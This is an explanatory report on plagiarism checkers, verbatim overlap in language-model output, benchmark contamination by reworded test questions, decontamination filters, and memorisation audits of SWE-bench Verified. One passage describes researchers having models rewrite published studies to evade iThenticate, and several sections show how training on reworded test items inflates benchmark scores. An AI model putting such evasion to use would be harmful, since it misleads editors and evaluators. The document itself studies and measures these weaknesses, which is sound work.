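- Turnitin's guides to the similarity score don't state how many consecutive words make a match, or how far the wording can differ from the source.
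- The company gives the size of its collections (billions of web pages, tens of thousands of periodicals) but not what share of any field's literature they contain.
- It gives a false positive rate for the AI-writing score but no error rates for the similarity score.
- It doesn't give the cut-off above which a sentence counts as AI-written.
- Copyleaks, a rival company, combines identical, slightly changed and paraphrased text "and more" into its own Similarity Score, without publishing the weights.

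Turnitin's AI-writing model also changes. In August 2025 it added detection of "bypassers", tools that disguise AI text. Updates don't alter old reports, so two essays submitted a few months apart may have been checked by different versions of the model.

### Copyleaks' 60%

In February 2024 Copyleaks announced that 59.7% of outputs from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, "contained some form of plagiarized content". Axios' *New report* (2024) carried the claim in its headline. OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-4, and the figure is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a good example of how a checker's output can turn into a statistic about AI.

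Copyleaks' *Do AI Models Plagiarize?* describes 1,045 outputs in 26 subjects, with an average length of 412 words. The company sorted what its software found into three categories:

| Category | Copyleaks' meaning | Outputs containing any |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | One-for-one copying | 45.7% |
| Minor changes | Small alterations, such as "slow" to "slowly" | 27.4% |
| Paraphrased text | Someone else's idea in new words, without credit | 46.5% |

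The three figures add up to 119.6%, so flagged outputs fell into two categories on average. Each figure is the percentage of outputs in a category, not the percentage of text that matched. The highest share of identical text in any output was 27% of the words, in a physics answer. Physics also had the highest average Similarity Score, at 31.3%. Copyleaks didn't give the minimum match length for putting an output in a category.

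The paraphrase category is the most doubtful. Under Copyleaks' definition, a correct explanation of Newton's second law in the model's own words counts as paraphrasing somebody's idea without credit. The results by subject raise the same doubt. Copyleaks found paraphrased text in 79.6% of physics outputs and 5.7% of theater outputs. Physics answers may contain more copying, or there may be fewer ways to explain a physical law than to discuss a play, and we can't tell which from the report.

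Copyleaks did not publish its prompts, so readers cannot tell whether it asked for textbook definitions or original essays. It also published no comparison with human writing, so readers cannot tell how much of the 59.7% is specific to the model. If the same software had flagged 55% of students' answers to the same questions, the finding would be that short texts on school subjects resemble one another. Copyleaks had a commercial interest in the result, and it tested only one model but wrote that nearly 60% of "AI-generated content" contains plagiarism. Its later post, *Is ChatGPT Plagiarism?*, repeats the figure and ends with an invitation to request a product demonstration.

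### A count with a human comparison

Aerni and colleagues, discussed earlier, did publish their method and compare models with people. They gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google models from 2024 a set of 3,696 ordinary prompts covering 15 tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a short story. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for strings from the outputs, ignoring any that the model could have taken from the prompt. On average, the share of text inside a string of at least 50 characters that also appears on the web ranged from 7% for Gemini to 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

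How much matching text a checker finds depends heavily on the minimum length it counts as a match. Almost every text, whether written by a person or a model, contained a 30-character string (five or six words) found online, while about 2.5% of model outputs contained a 100-character match. A checker with a low enough minimum could report "identical text" in nearly all human writing, so Copyleaks' 45.7% means little without its minimum.

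The human comparison used 1,000 short stories and 1,000 plain-language explanations that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompts, along with 4,388 film reviews. The median overlap was zero for the human texts and as high as 7.5% for the models, so common phrases alone are unlikely to explain the difference. When the models wrote news articles about real events, overlap was almost twice as high for events that happened before their training data ended as for later ones, which suggests that the overlap comes from the training data.

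Model-written encyclopedia articles had the highest overlap of any task, over 27%, but the study had no human-written ones to compare them with. People writing reference articles might well overlap more with the web than people casually explaining something on Reddit. Plagiarised film reviews also raise the human average. Of 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 repeated older reviews on the same site and 21 came from other websites. The true difference between models and honest writers is therefore probably larger than the study's averages suggest.

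An exact-match rule flags some text that wasn't copied and misses some that was. It counts stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two people could easily write independently. It misses any copy with a word changed every 40 characters or so, and the blogger's version of the Varn story would score zero against the newspaper's. The web collection ended in March 2022, so the rule also misses anything the models took from later pages.

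When the researchers instructed the models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for Llama 3.1 fell from about 16% to about 6%, although models still occasionally repeated strings of 600 to 700 characters. Because exact matching misses paraphrase, it can't show whether the model relied less on its training data or reworded the same material.

### Checkers tested on reworded text

Independent tests have found the same weakness in commercial checkers for years. Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020), in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, tested 15 systems in 2018 and 2019 on documents in eight languages. They copied passages, replaced words with synonyms, or paraphrased the text by hand. They read each report and scored it from 0 to 5 for how much of the copying it had found, with 5 for all or almost all and 2 for half or less. They ignored the systems' own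 percentages, which they considered potentially misleading. The scores below are for text from Wikipedia, averaged over the languages.

| Checker | Copied unchanged | Synonyms replaced | Paraphrased by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urkund | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Turnitin | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| PlagiarismCheck.org | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Unicheck | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Wikipedia is the easiest source because every company can index it. Across all the sources, Turnitin scored only 2.8 for unchanged copying. None of the systems found a Slovak paper from an open-access journal. The test left out paywalled texts, partly because another vendor had complained that Turnitin's access to publishers' databases was an unfair advantage. Turnitin may therefore do better on journal articles than this test shows. Turnitin scored 0.3 on translated text.

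*Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021) shows the separate effects of database coverage and rewording on Turnitin's results. Turnitin matched 98.7% of unaltered Wikipedia text and 84% of unaltered arXiv papers, but only 5.4% of unaltered student theses. Software that automatically replaces words reduced the average match on Wikipedia text to between 31% and 74%, depending on the tool. A plagiarist could thus avoid detection by changing the words or by choosing a source that Turnitin hadn't indexed.

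Aydin, Karaarslan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Academic Writing*, had several models paraphrase the abstracts of 40 papers on digital models in healthcare, then ran the results through iThenticate. The match rate was 57% for GPT-4o mini, 46% for GPT-4o, 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The study also found that the paraphrases overlapped strongly in meaning with the originals. The percentages therefore mostly reflect how far each model changes the wording, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's lower rate does not mean that it borrowed less than GPT-4o mini.

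Later that year Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, tested what a dishonest author could get past a journal. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite published health studies with instructions to avoid plagiarism detection, and then altered the numbers. Each paper took about two hours. In August 2025, iThenticate gave the three papers overall scores of 26%, 19% and 14%, excluding the bibliography. Springer Nature advises editors to look mainly at the score for each source, and generally treats 1% to 5% as no sign of plagiarism. No source scored above 5% for any of the papers.

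Three documents are too few to estimate how often this would work. The researchers didn't run honest papers on the same topics through iThenticate, so it's unclear whether similarity scores of 14% to 26% are unusual for health studies that use the same public dataset and statistical methods. But the test shows that a paper made entirely from published work can pass the check as the publisher's guidance describes it.

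### What a flag or a clean report justifies

A similarity match justifies opening the matched source and comparing the two texts. The reader can then exclude quotations, references and stock phrases, and check dates and drafts to find out which text came first. Foltýnek and colleagues recommend that companies drop the single percentage, because institutions use it to decide cases. They suggest reporting measures such as the number of matching passages and the length of the longest one. Where the rules restrict AI use, an AI-writing flag may justify asking a student how the essay was written, but it is not evidence that the student copied from anyone.

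The value of a clean similarity report as evidence against copying depends on the kind of copying. Suppose that 10% of the papers an editor receives are copies and that 98% of honest papers get a clean report. If the copies are word for word from indexed sources, perhaps 2% of them would get a clean report, and a clean report would lower the chance that a paper is a copy from 10% to about 0.2%. If language models have reworded the copies and 90% of them get a clean report, the chance falls only to 9.3%. These rates are invented, since Turnitin publishes none for its similarity score, but the tests on reworded text suggest that the second case is closer to what an editor now faces when someone copies deliberately.

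## Reworded test questions in training data

Commercial checkers find copied text but miss much reworded text, and developers of language models have the same difficulty with their training data. A test question no longer measures a model's ability to solve new problems if the question was in its training data, so most developers search the data for benchmark questions and delete the matches. OpenAI counted any run of 13 words shared with a test question as contamination for GPT-3, and any shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4, but a reworded question can pass both checks.

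### Training on reworded tests

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much a model can gain from training on test questions that pass contamination checks. A strong language model reworded each benchmark question, and tried again if a detector, such as n-gram overlap, still flagged the new version. One school maths problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". The reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and keeps the same story, numbers and answer, but the two problems share no run of ten words.

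The researchers trained Llama 2 and its programming variant, CodeLlama, on the reworded questions and then tested both models on the originals. The scores below are for the 13-billion-parameter versions.

| Benchmark | Content | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 36.0% | 81.1% |

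GPT-4, then the strongest model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. A model trained on a Chinese translation of the MMLU test scored 80.9%, almost as high as a model trained on a reworded version.

The experiment was deliberately extreme. The training set was a reworded copy of the whole test, and the MMLU models trained on it for 16 passes. The result shows that a model can benefit from contamination that text matching misses, but not how much such contamination ordinary training data contains.

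### The LLM decontaminator

Yang and colleagues also built a detector for reworded questions, called the LLM decontaminator. For each test question, an embedding search picks the *k* training items closest to it in meaning. An LLM judge (they used GPT-4) then reads each pair and answers "True" if the training item could be a rewording of the test question. With *k* set to 1, checking the 164 problems of HumanEval takes 164 judgments, however large the training dataset.

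The researchers compared methods on sets of 200 pairs. Half the pairs in each set matched a test question with a reworded or translated version of it, and the other half matched questions at random. The results are F1 scores, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Pairs | Shared run of ten words | Embedding similarity | LLM decontaminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology, reworded | 0 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
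| US history, reworded | 0 | 0.805 | 0.970 |
| US history, translated into Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Python problems, reworded | 0 | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| Python problems, translated into C | 0 | 0.774 | 0.974 |

Embeddings were more accurate than the judge on reworded sociology questions, but the judge worked on every subject and language without a cut-off. An embedding search needs one, and the right value varies. Different algebra questions are so similar that a cut-off of 0.4 would flag many of them, while a cut-off of 0.8 would miss reworded sociology questions. An embedding model trained on several languages scored 0.985 on the Chinese history questions but only 0.111 on the English ones.

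The test was easier than a real audit because half the pairs were copies, a far higher share than in a training set, and the methods didn't have to find the pairs themselves. The scores therefore don't measure how often an embedding search would have found the reworded question among millions of other texts. That search step limited the plagiarism detectors in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

Yang and colleagues then ran the decontaminator on public datasets. In a sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, it found reworded versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model wrote, it found reworded versions of 21. One CodeAlpaca exercise is to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, which is also a HumanEval problem. Probably nobody copied it, since this is among the first exercises in many programming courses, but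 training on CodeAlpaca still exposes a model to that test question.

### Soft contamination

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, extend the idea of a duplicate well beyond rewording. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items soft contamination.

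One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners. The test task is to find, in a string of 0s and 1s, the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any unbroken stretch. In the duplicate from the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. The two have almost no wording in common, but replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. The string 1100010 becomes −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, and the largest sum is 3, from the three +1s in a row. Kadane's algorithm, a textbook method, solves both. It adds up the numbers from left to right, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and records the highest total.

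Under this definition, a training problem counts as a duplicate if it is harder than the test problem and includes it, because anyone who can solve the training problem can also solve the test problem. An easier problem that covers only part of the test problem does not count.

An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), acknowledges that duplicates can arise when people independently invent similar problems. A duplicate alone therefore does not prove that anyone copied the benchmark.

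### The search through Olmo 3's data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search it. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from the later training that turned the model into an assistant, about 260 GB of text in total. Embedding this text took two days on eight high-end graphics processors.

For each test question, a program searched each of five training datasets for the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to the question, then kept either the closest 100 or a random 100 of them. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text duplicated the question and, if so, what kind of duplicate it was. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the flagged pairs to determine whether the training text supplied the algorithm needed to solve the test question.

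Cosine similarity helped identify likely duplicates, but even a high score did not confirm one. Fewer than 1% of pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8.

The search found at least one duplicate for all 257 MBPP problems in the test set and for 75.9% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Easier contest problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so an audit that retrieved only one match per problem (*k* = 1) would have reported much less contamination.

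Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs of test and training problems they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. Because the judge misses real duplicates, they call their totals lower bounds.

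That conclusion is safer for the number of duplicates than for the share of problems with at least one. If the judge reads 100 candidates for each problem and wrongly flags one innocent pair in 70, it will report a "duplicate" for 76% of the problems even if none exists. The hand-labelled sample had only 46 CodeForces pairs that were not duplicates (23 related and 23 unrelated), and a judge with that error rate would get all 46 right about half the time. The second check by Gemini 3 Pro must have removed some false alarms, but the reported error rates appear to describe the first judge alone.

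Another language model's classification of the confirmed pairs suggests that many are real duplicates. It classed 15% of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs as near-verbatim restatements and 10% as paraphrases, but 63% as different problems with the same algorithm. For MBPP, 43% were different problems with the same algorithm, and another 23% were training problems that included the test problem as a special case. If only restatements, paraphrases and translations counted as duplicates, only about three in ten of the pairs on either benchmark would qualify. The researchers do not report what share of test problems would still have a duplicate under that definition.

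### What the published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then rebuilt the filters that several developers have described and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the share of these pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.1% | 0.1% |
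| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The Claude filter looks for runs of 20 words, so it catches less than one that looks for 13.

This poor result is partly due to how the pairs were chosen. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Olmo team had already run an n-gram filter over the data for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, so similar filters could be tested only on the copies it had missed. The team concentrated on midtraining because models seem to memorise most strongly near the end of training, and some exact copies remained in other data. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

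The low figures also depend on the broad definition. These filters were not meant to connect the string of 0s and 1s with the sum of a list, and no text filter could do so.

Filters of this type are still common. The K2 team, which trained the open K2-Horizon models, scanned its data for runs of eight tokens shared with any of 208 benchmarks and removed 88,625 documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026) states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions. This gap matters because the data includes public web collections in which about three quarters of the tokens are synthetic, such as machine-made rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs.

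Other teams treat a count of zero as evidence that their training data is uncontaminated. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long chains of reasoning, reports no shared run of eight tokens between its training data and a set of competition problems, and calls its result on those problems "contamination-free". *Tmax* (2026), a paper on an agent that works in a computer's command line, reports 0% overlap under the 13-token rule. Both checks rule out long verbatim copies but can miss reworded questions.

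*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports a test of such filtering on a translated training corpus. An n-gram filter flagged 34,969 source documents per language, and models trained with and without them learned at the same pace. Either contamination this rare does no harm, or the filter removed too little of the harmful material to make a difference, and the experiment can't show which.

NVIDIA checks its post-training data with a method similar to the LLM decontaminator, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). N-gram overlap and embedding similarity each select candidate pairs, and an LLM judge sorts the pairs into types. Direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods count as contamination, but similar style does not. The team tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of unrelated questions from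 the same fields. It caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, with one false alarm.

NVIDIA's filter removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. That is far below the 76% and 100% that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3. The benchmarks and data differ, and so does the standard, since NVIDIA removed only matches the judge considered severe. The filter also covered leaked methods, which shows that the broad definition is no longer limited to academic work.

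### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Duplicates in the training data affect a benchmark score only if the model learns from them. To test whether it does, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model further) on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, and then tested it on the original questions from both halves. If the model had only memorised answers, its score on the unseen half should not improve.

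MuSR, one of the three, contains several kinds of long reasoning puzzle told as stories. The researchers used only its 250 murder mysteries, which a program generates from a tree of facts about two suspects. This made duplicates easy to produce. The researchers had a model write a new story around the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that did not affect the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training items.

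As a negative control, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate texts in its training data that were closest to the test questions by cosine similarity. The table shows accuracy in rounded percentages, with a range where there were several kinds of duplicate.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half | Similar texts, not duplicates |
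|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66 | 88 / 87 | 86–88 / 86–88 | 65–69 |
| MBPP | 46 | 63 / 49 | 55 / 54 | 49 |
| ZebraLogic | 37 | 48 / 43 | 28–39 / 28–37 | 23 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy as much as exact copies did, by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the seen half, which looks like memorisation, while semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the smaller of these gains could be chance. Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, where about half of the questions had already leaked into Olmo 3's training.

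Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern on MuSR shallow generalisation, meaning that the fine-tuned models improve on other questions in the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. On TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, the models scored 28% to 30%, compared with 28% before fine-tuning.

The control with similar texts matters because any extra practice could raise a score. If training on any text close to the test questions improved accuracy, the gains could not be attributed to duplication, and developers would have no particular reason to remove duplicates. The similar texts barely changed accuracy on MuSR and MBPP and lowered it on ZebraLogic.

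But this control is weaker than it looks for MuSR, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing like the MuSR mysteries. The highest cosine similarity to any of them was only about 0.4, so the "similar" texts were just the nearest ones available. The results on the unseen half also complicate the claim that duplication drives the gains. By design, the training items were other mysteries of the same type, not duplicates of the unseen questions, and they helped as much as duplicates did. The model probably learned how this kind of generated mystery works, with its two suspects and their means, motive and opportunity, more than any particular case.

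### Duplicates at a natural rate

Training only on duplicates is as artificial as Yang and colleagues' setup, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with a smaller share of them. They estimated that, for a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, replacing 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen questions. A clean run kept all the ordinary examples, and a third run used 500 exact copies instead. The figures are accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

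| Model | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates in the training data raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on questions the models had never seen. The evidence is strongest for the two Qwen models, which were already ahead of their clean runs after five passes. Olmo 3 showed no difference at that point, and part of its later gap came from the clean run's accuracy falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

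The "natural" dose was probably higher than a real corpus would contain for one set of 250 mysteries, unless a developer had added the material. Olmo 3's data had no duplicates of MuSR questions, so the experiment used the rate from MBPP, whose beginner tasks are very common. If each of the 257 MBPP problems had its own separate duplicates at that rate, they would make up 10% of all the training data, so many training items must duplicate several problems at once. In the experiment, each duplicate matched only one question, and MuSR-style mysteries therefore made up 5% of the training set.

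By contrast, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* pretrained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on web text that included copies of the MATH test, a set of competition problems. Scores rose through superficial memorisation rather than generalisation. The copies were exact and the models tiny, and Spiesberger and colleagues' exact copies also did little to improve Olmo 3's scores on unseen questions. Together, the results suggest that varied duplicates are more likely than repeated copies to teach a model how a benchmark works.

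### Objections to the broad definition

The functional definition counts any training item that teaches the standard method for solving a test problem as a duplicate. By that rule, every textbook chapter on Kadane's algorithm contaminates MBPP, and no developer could remove all such material without removing much of what a programmer needs to know. MBPP has duplicates for 100% of its problems, which may mainly show that it tests common exercises.

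The judges also applied a looser rule than the definition, which requires the training problem to be enough to solve the test problem. For CodeForces, they had to decide whether seeing the training problem "could help solve the test problem". In the final check, they had to decide whether it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. In one contest problem, the solver must colour numbered points so that joined points get different colours, and two points are joined if combining their numbers with a certain binary operation gives a prime. In a training item, points are joined if their numbers differ by a prime. Colouring each point by its remainder after division by four solves both, because no prime is divisible by four. The first judge labelled this pair only "related", but a judge could easily have answered yes to the question in the final check.

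The claim of shallow generalisation depends on scores on related benchmarks staying flat, and the evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score 24%, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. The control for the logic puzzles was a set of school science questions, which test a different skill. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was the best match because it tests the same skill and the model already scored 55% on it. After training on semantic duplicates, that score rose to 67%, a bigger gain than on MBPP itself.

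Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that flat scores on the other controls are only weak evidence, and recommend choosing control benchmarks on which the model already scores well above chance. In the earlier version of their paper, they suggested that their varied MBPP duplicates had forced the model to generalise. If so, training on duplicates can teach a transferable skill, and the higher benchmark score partly reflects that skill.

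Another objection is that people also learn from similar problems, and nobody accuses students of cheating for practising on past papers. Some AI researchers argue that developers should try to include every common task in the training data, so that models rarely face anything unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues consider this a valid goal but say that anyone who pursues it should disclose that the test no longer measures performance on new kinds of problem. They add that even perfect interpolation between known examples may not be equivalent in practice to solving new kinds of problem. They also warn against concluding from their results that the gains are illusory, and call them "confounded" instead.

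Which side is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company choosing a model to write routine Python functions has little reason to worry if the model was trained on thousands of them, because its users will ask for the same functions. A researcher who cites the same score as evidence of reasoning on unfamiliar problems has a much weaker case. Training on a paraphrase of an actual test question is a problem for both, because it can raise the score without improving the model's ability to do anything else.

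Some test-like questions are hard to classify as either practice or leakage. Yang and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother, and a second question with the same structure but different names and numbers. They worry that a model trained on such pairs would memorise the solution pattern, but leave open whether this should count as contamination. An audit therefore needs to state its definition of contamination and count each type of match separately, as both NVIDIA's judge and Spiesberger and colleagues' classification do.

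Such a count requires the training data, which the developers of most leading models do not release. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to conclude from their findings that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, because its developers are among the few who let anyone check their data.

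## Auditing a benchmark when the training data is secret: SWE-bench Verified

When a developer keeps its training data secret, an outside auditor can study only how the model behaves. The best-known such audit concerns SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and which became the standard test of AI coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Many of the tasks had faulty tests, and every model the company examined could reproduce, for some tasks, details that were not in the prompt.

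The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. Each task gives the model an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's programmers later resolved, and the code as it stood before the fix. The model has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken. The programmers' fix, called the gold patch, serves as the reference. For SWE-bench Verified, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500.

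The issues, the code and the fixes are all public, so a developer that trains on public code can easily include them.

### Asking a model what it remembers

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the remark that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

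The company then automated the search for such memories. GPT-5 acted as examiner and had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 rounds it questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, changing its approach in response to their answers. A judge model rated how much information about the task each answer contained beyond what the question had given away. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that the examiner had not leaked too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

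| Task | What the prompt contained | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| django-11451 (GPT-5.2) | Identifier and part of the issue's title, about a database query when the username is missing | The two lines that the fix added |
| astropy-13236 (Claude Opus 4.5) | Identifier and the subject, an automatic conversion of certain arrays | The file, the function, a comment and the code below it |
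| django-11099 (Gemini 3 Flash) | Identifier only | The subject of the issue and the corrected line of code |

OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that produced strong evidence or report a negative control, such as tasks written after the models' training ended. It did run the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where leaks were much rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This makes it less likely that persistent questioning alone can make a model appear to remember any task, whether or not it saw the task in training.

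In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human examiners and four other models to estimate how common recall is. The examiners revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether the models supplied details not yet revealed. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but the lower grades of recall included naming the right file or function, which a model could do from general knowledge of Django. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the fix or its tests.

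### How much a match proves

As with the Erdős proofs, the significance of a match depends on how likely an independent writer would be to produce the same thing. The fix for django-11451 stops a login function from searching the database when the username or password is missing. It adds `if username is None or password is None`, followed by a `return`. Many programmers who had read the issue would write the same condition.

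Suppose that 40% of them would, that a model which remembers the fix would do so 90% of the time, and that the auditor starts by putting the chance of recall at 10%. The match then raises that chance only to 20%. GPT-5.2 also put the lines in the wrong place. The real fix comes after code that looks for the username under another label, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put the check at the top of the function, where it would reject a valid login that used the other label.

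A match on an arbitrary name is stronger evidence. One task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, is to make diagrams show type hints, which are notes on the kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. If 2% of independent programmers would choose that name and the other figures stay the same, a match raises the suspicion from 10% to 83%.

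That 2% is a guess, and the true share may well be higher, because "annotation" is the usual Python term for a type hint and the same file already has a function called `get_visibility`. A model with a 2% chance of guessing the name has about a 73% chance of guessing it at least once in 64 attempts. One success among many attempts is therefore weak evidence, but using the name nearly every time is strong evidence.

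A long comment is less likely to be reproduced by coincidence. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced this one from Astropy, a toolkit for astronomers: "Structured ndarray gets viewed as a mixin unless already a valid mixin class". A 13-word match this specific means the model had almost certainly seen Astropy's code. But the gold patch shows that the comment belonged to the old code, which the fix deleted. A model trained on an earlier copy of Astropy would have seen the comment, and the benchmark itself gives the model that code to work on. The comment is therefore good evidence that the model had seen Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

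The strength of a match as evidence also depends on the prompt. The fix for django-11099 changes `$` to `\Z` in the pattern for valid usernames, because in Python `$` also allows a line break at the end. This is a standard fix, so a model given the issue could easily find it. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier, which contains no hint about usernames. Its answer is strong evidence that it had seen this task, even though it paraphrased the issue loosely.

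Faulty tests make this kind of memory more useful. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark. Some of the tests required names that the issue didn't state, and others checked for functions it didn't describe. If a model could pass those tasks only by having seen them before, a model that hadn't could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would have depended increasingly on exposure.

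The examiner's method finds recall that shows up in wording or specific details. But a model that has learned how the programmers fixed a bug might write the same solution in its own code. Its answer would look like competent work, and the judge would have no distinctive detail to flag. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen a task.

Comparing finished solutions with the reference code can also miss copying that isn't verbatim. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that tests written by AI agents typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference, which is evidence against verbatim recall but not against a remembered approach. High overlap is more informative. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measured the share of each agent's 12-token sequences that also occur in the original program. Three Claude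 models exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. Since those eight worked from the same specifications, the specifications probably don't force such similar code. High overlap did not guarantee that the program worked.

### Rewording the questions

Another test compares a model's scores on original and reworded questions. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on the reworded ones. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models this way on 100 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that Yang and colleagues had used. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an "indirect" version that described key subjects instead of naming them.

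| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Scores could fall for reasons other than memorisation. GPT-4o may have made some questions vaguer or changed their answers by mistake. An indirect question is also harder, because the reader must first work out what it refers to. But GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on its own paraphrases, so rewording can also make questions easier, at least for the model that did the rewording. Scores can also change by chance. If rewording changed a model's result on 25 of 100 questions at random, a net change of up to ten points in either direction would not be unusual.

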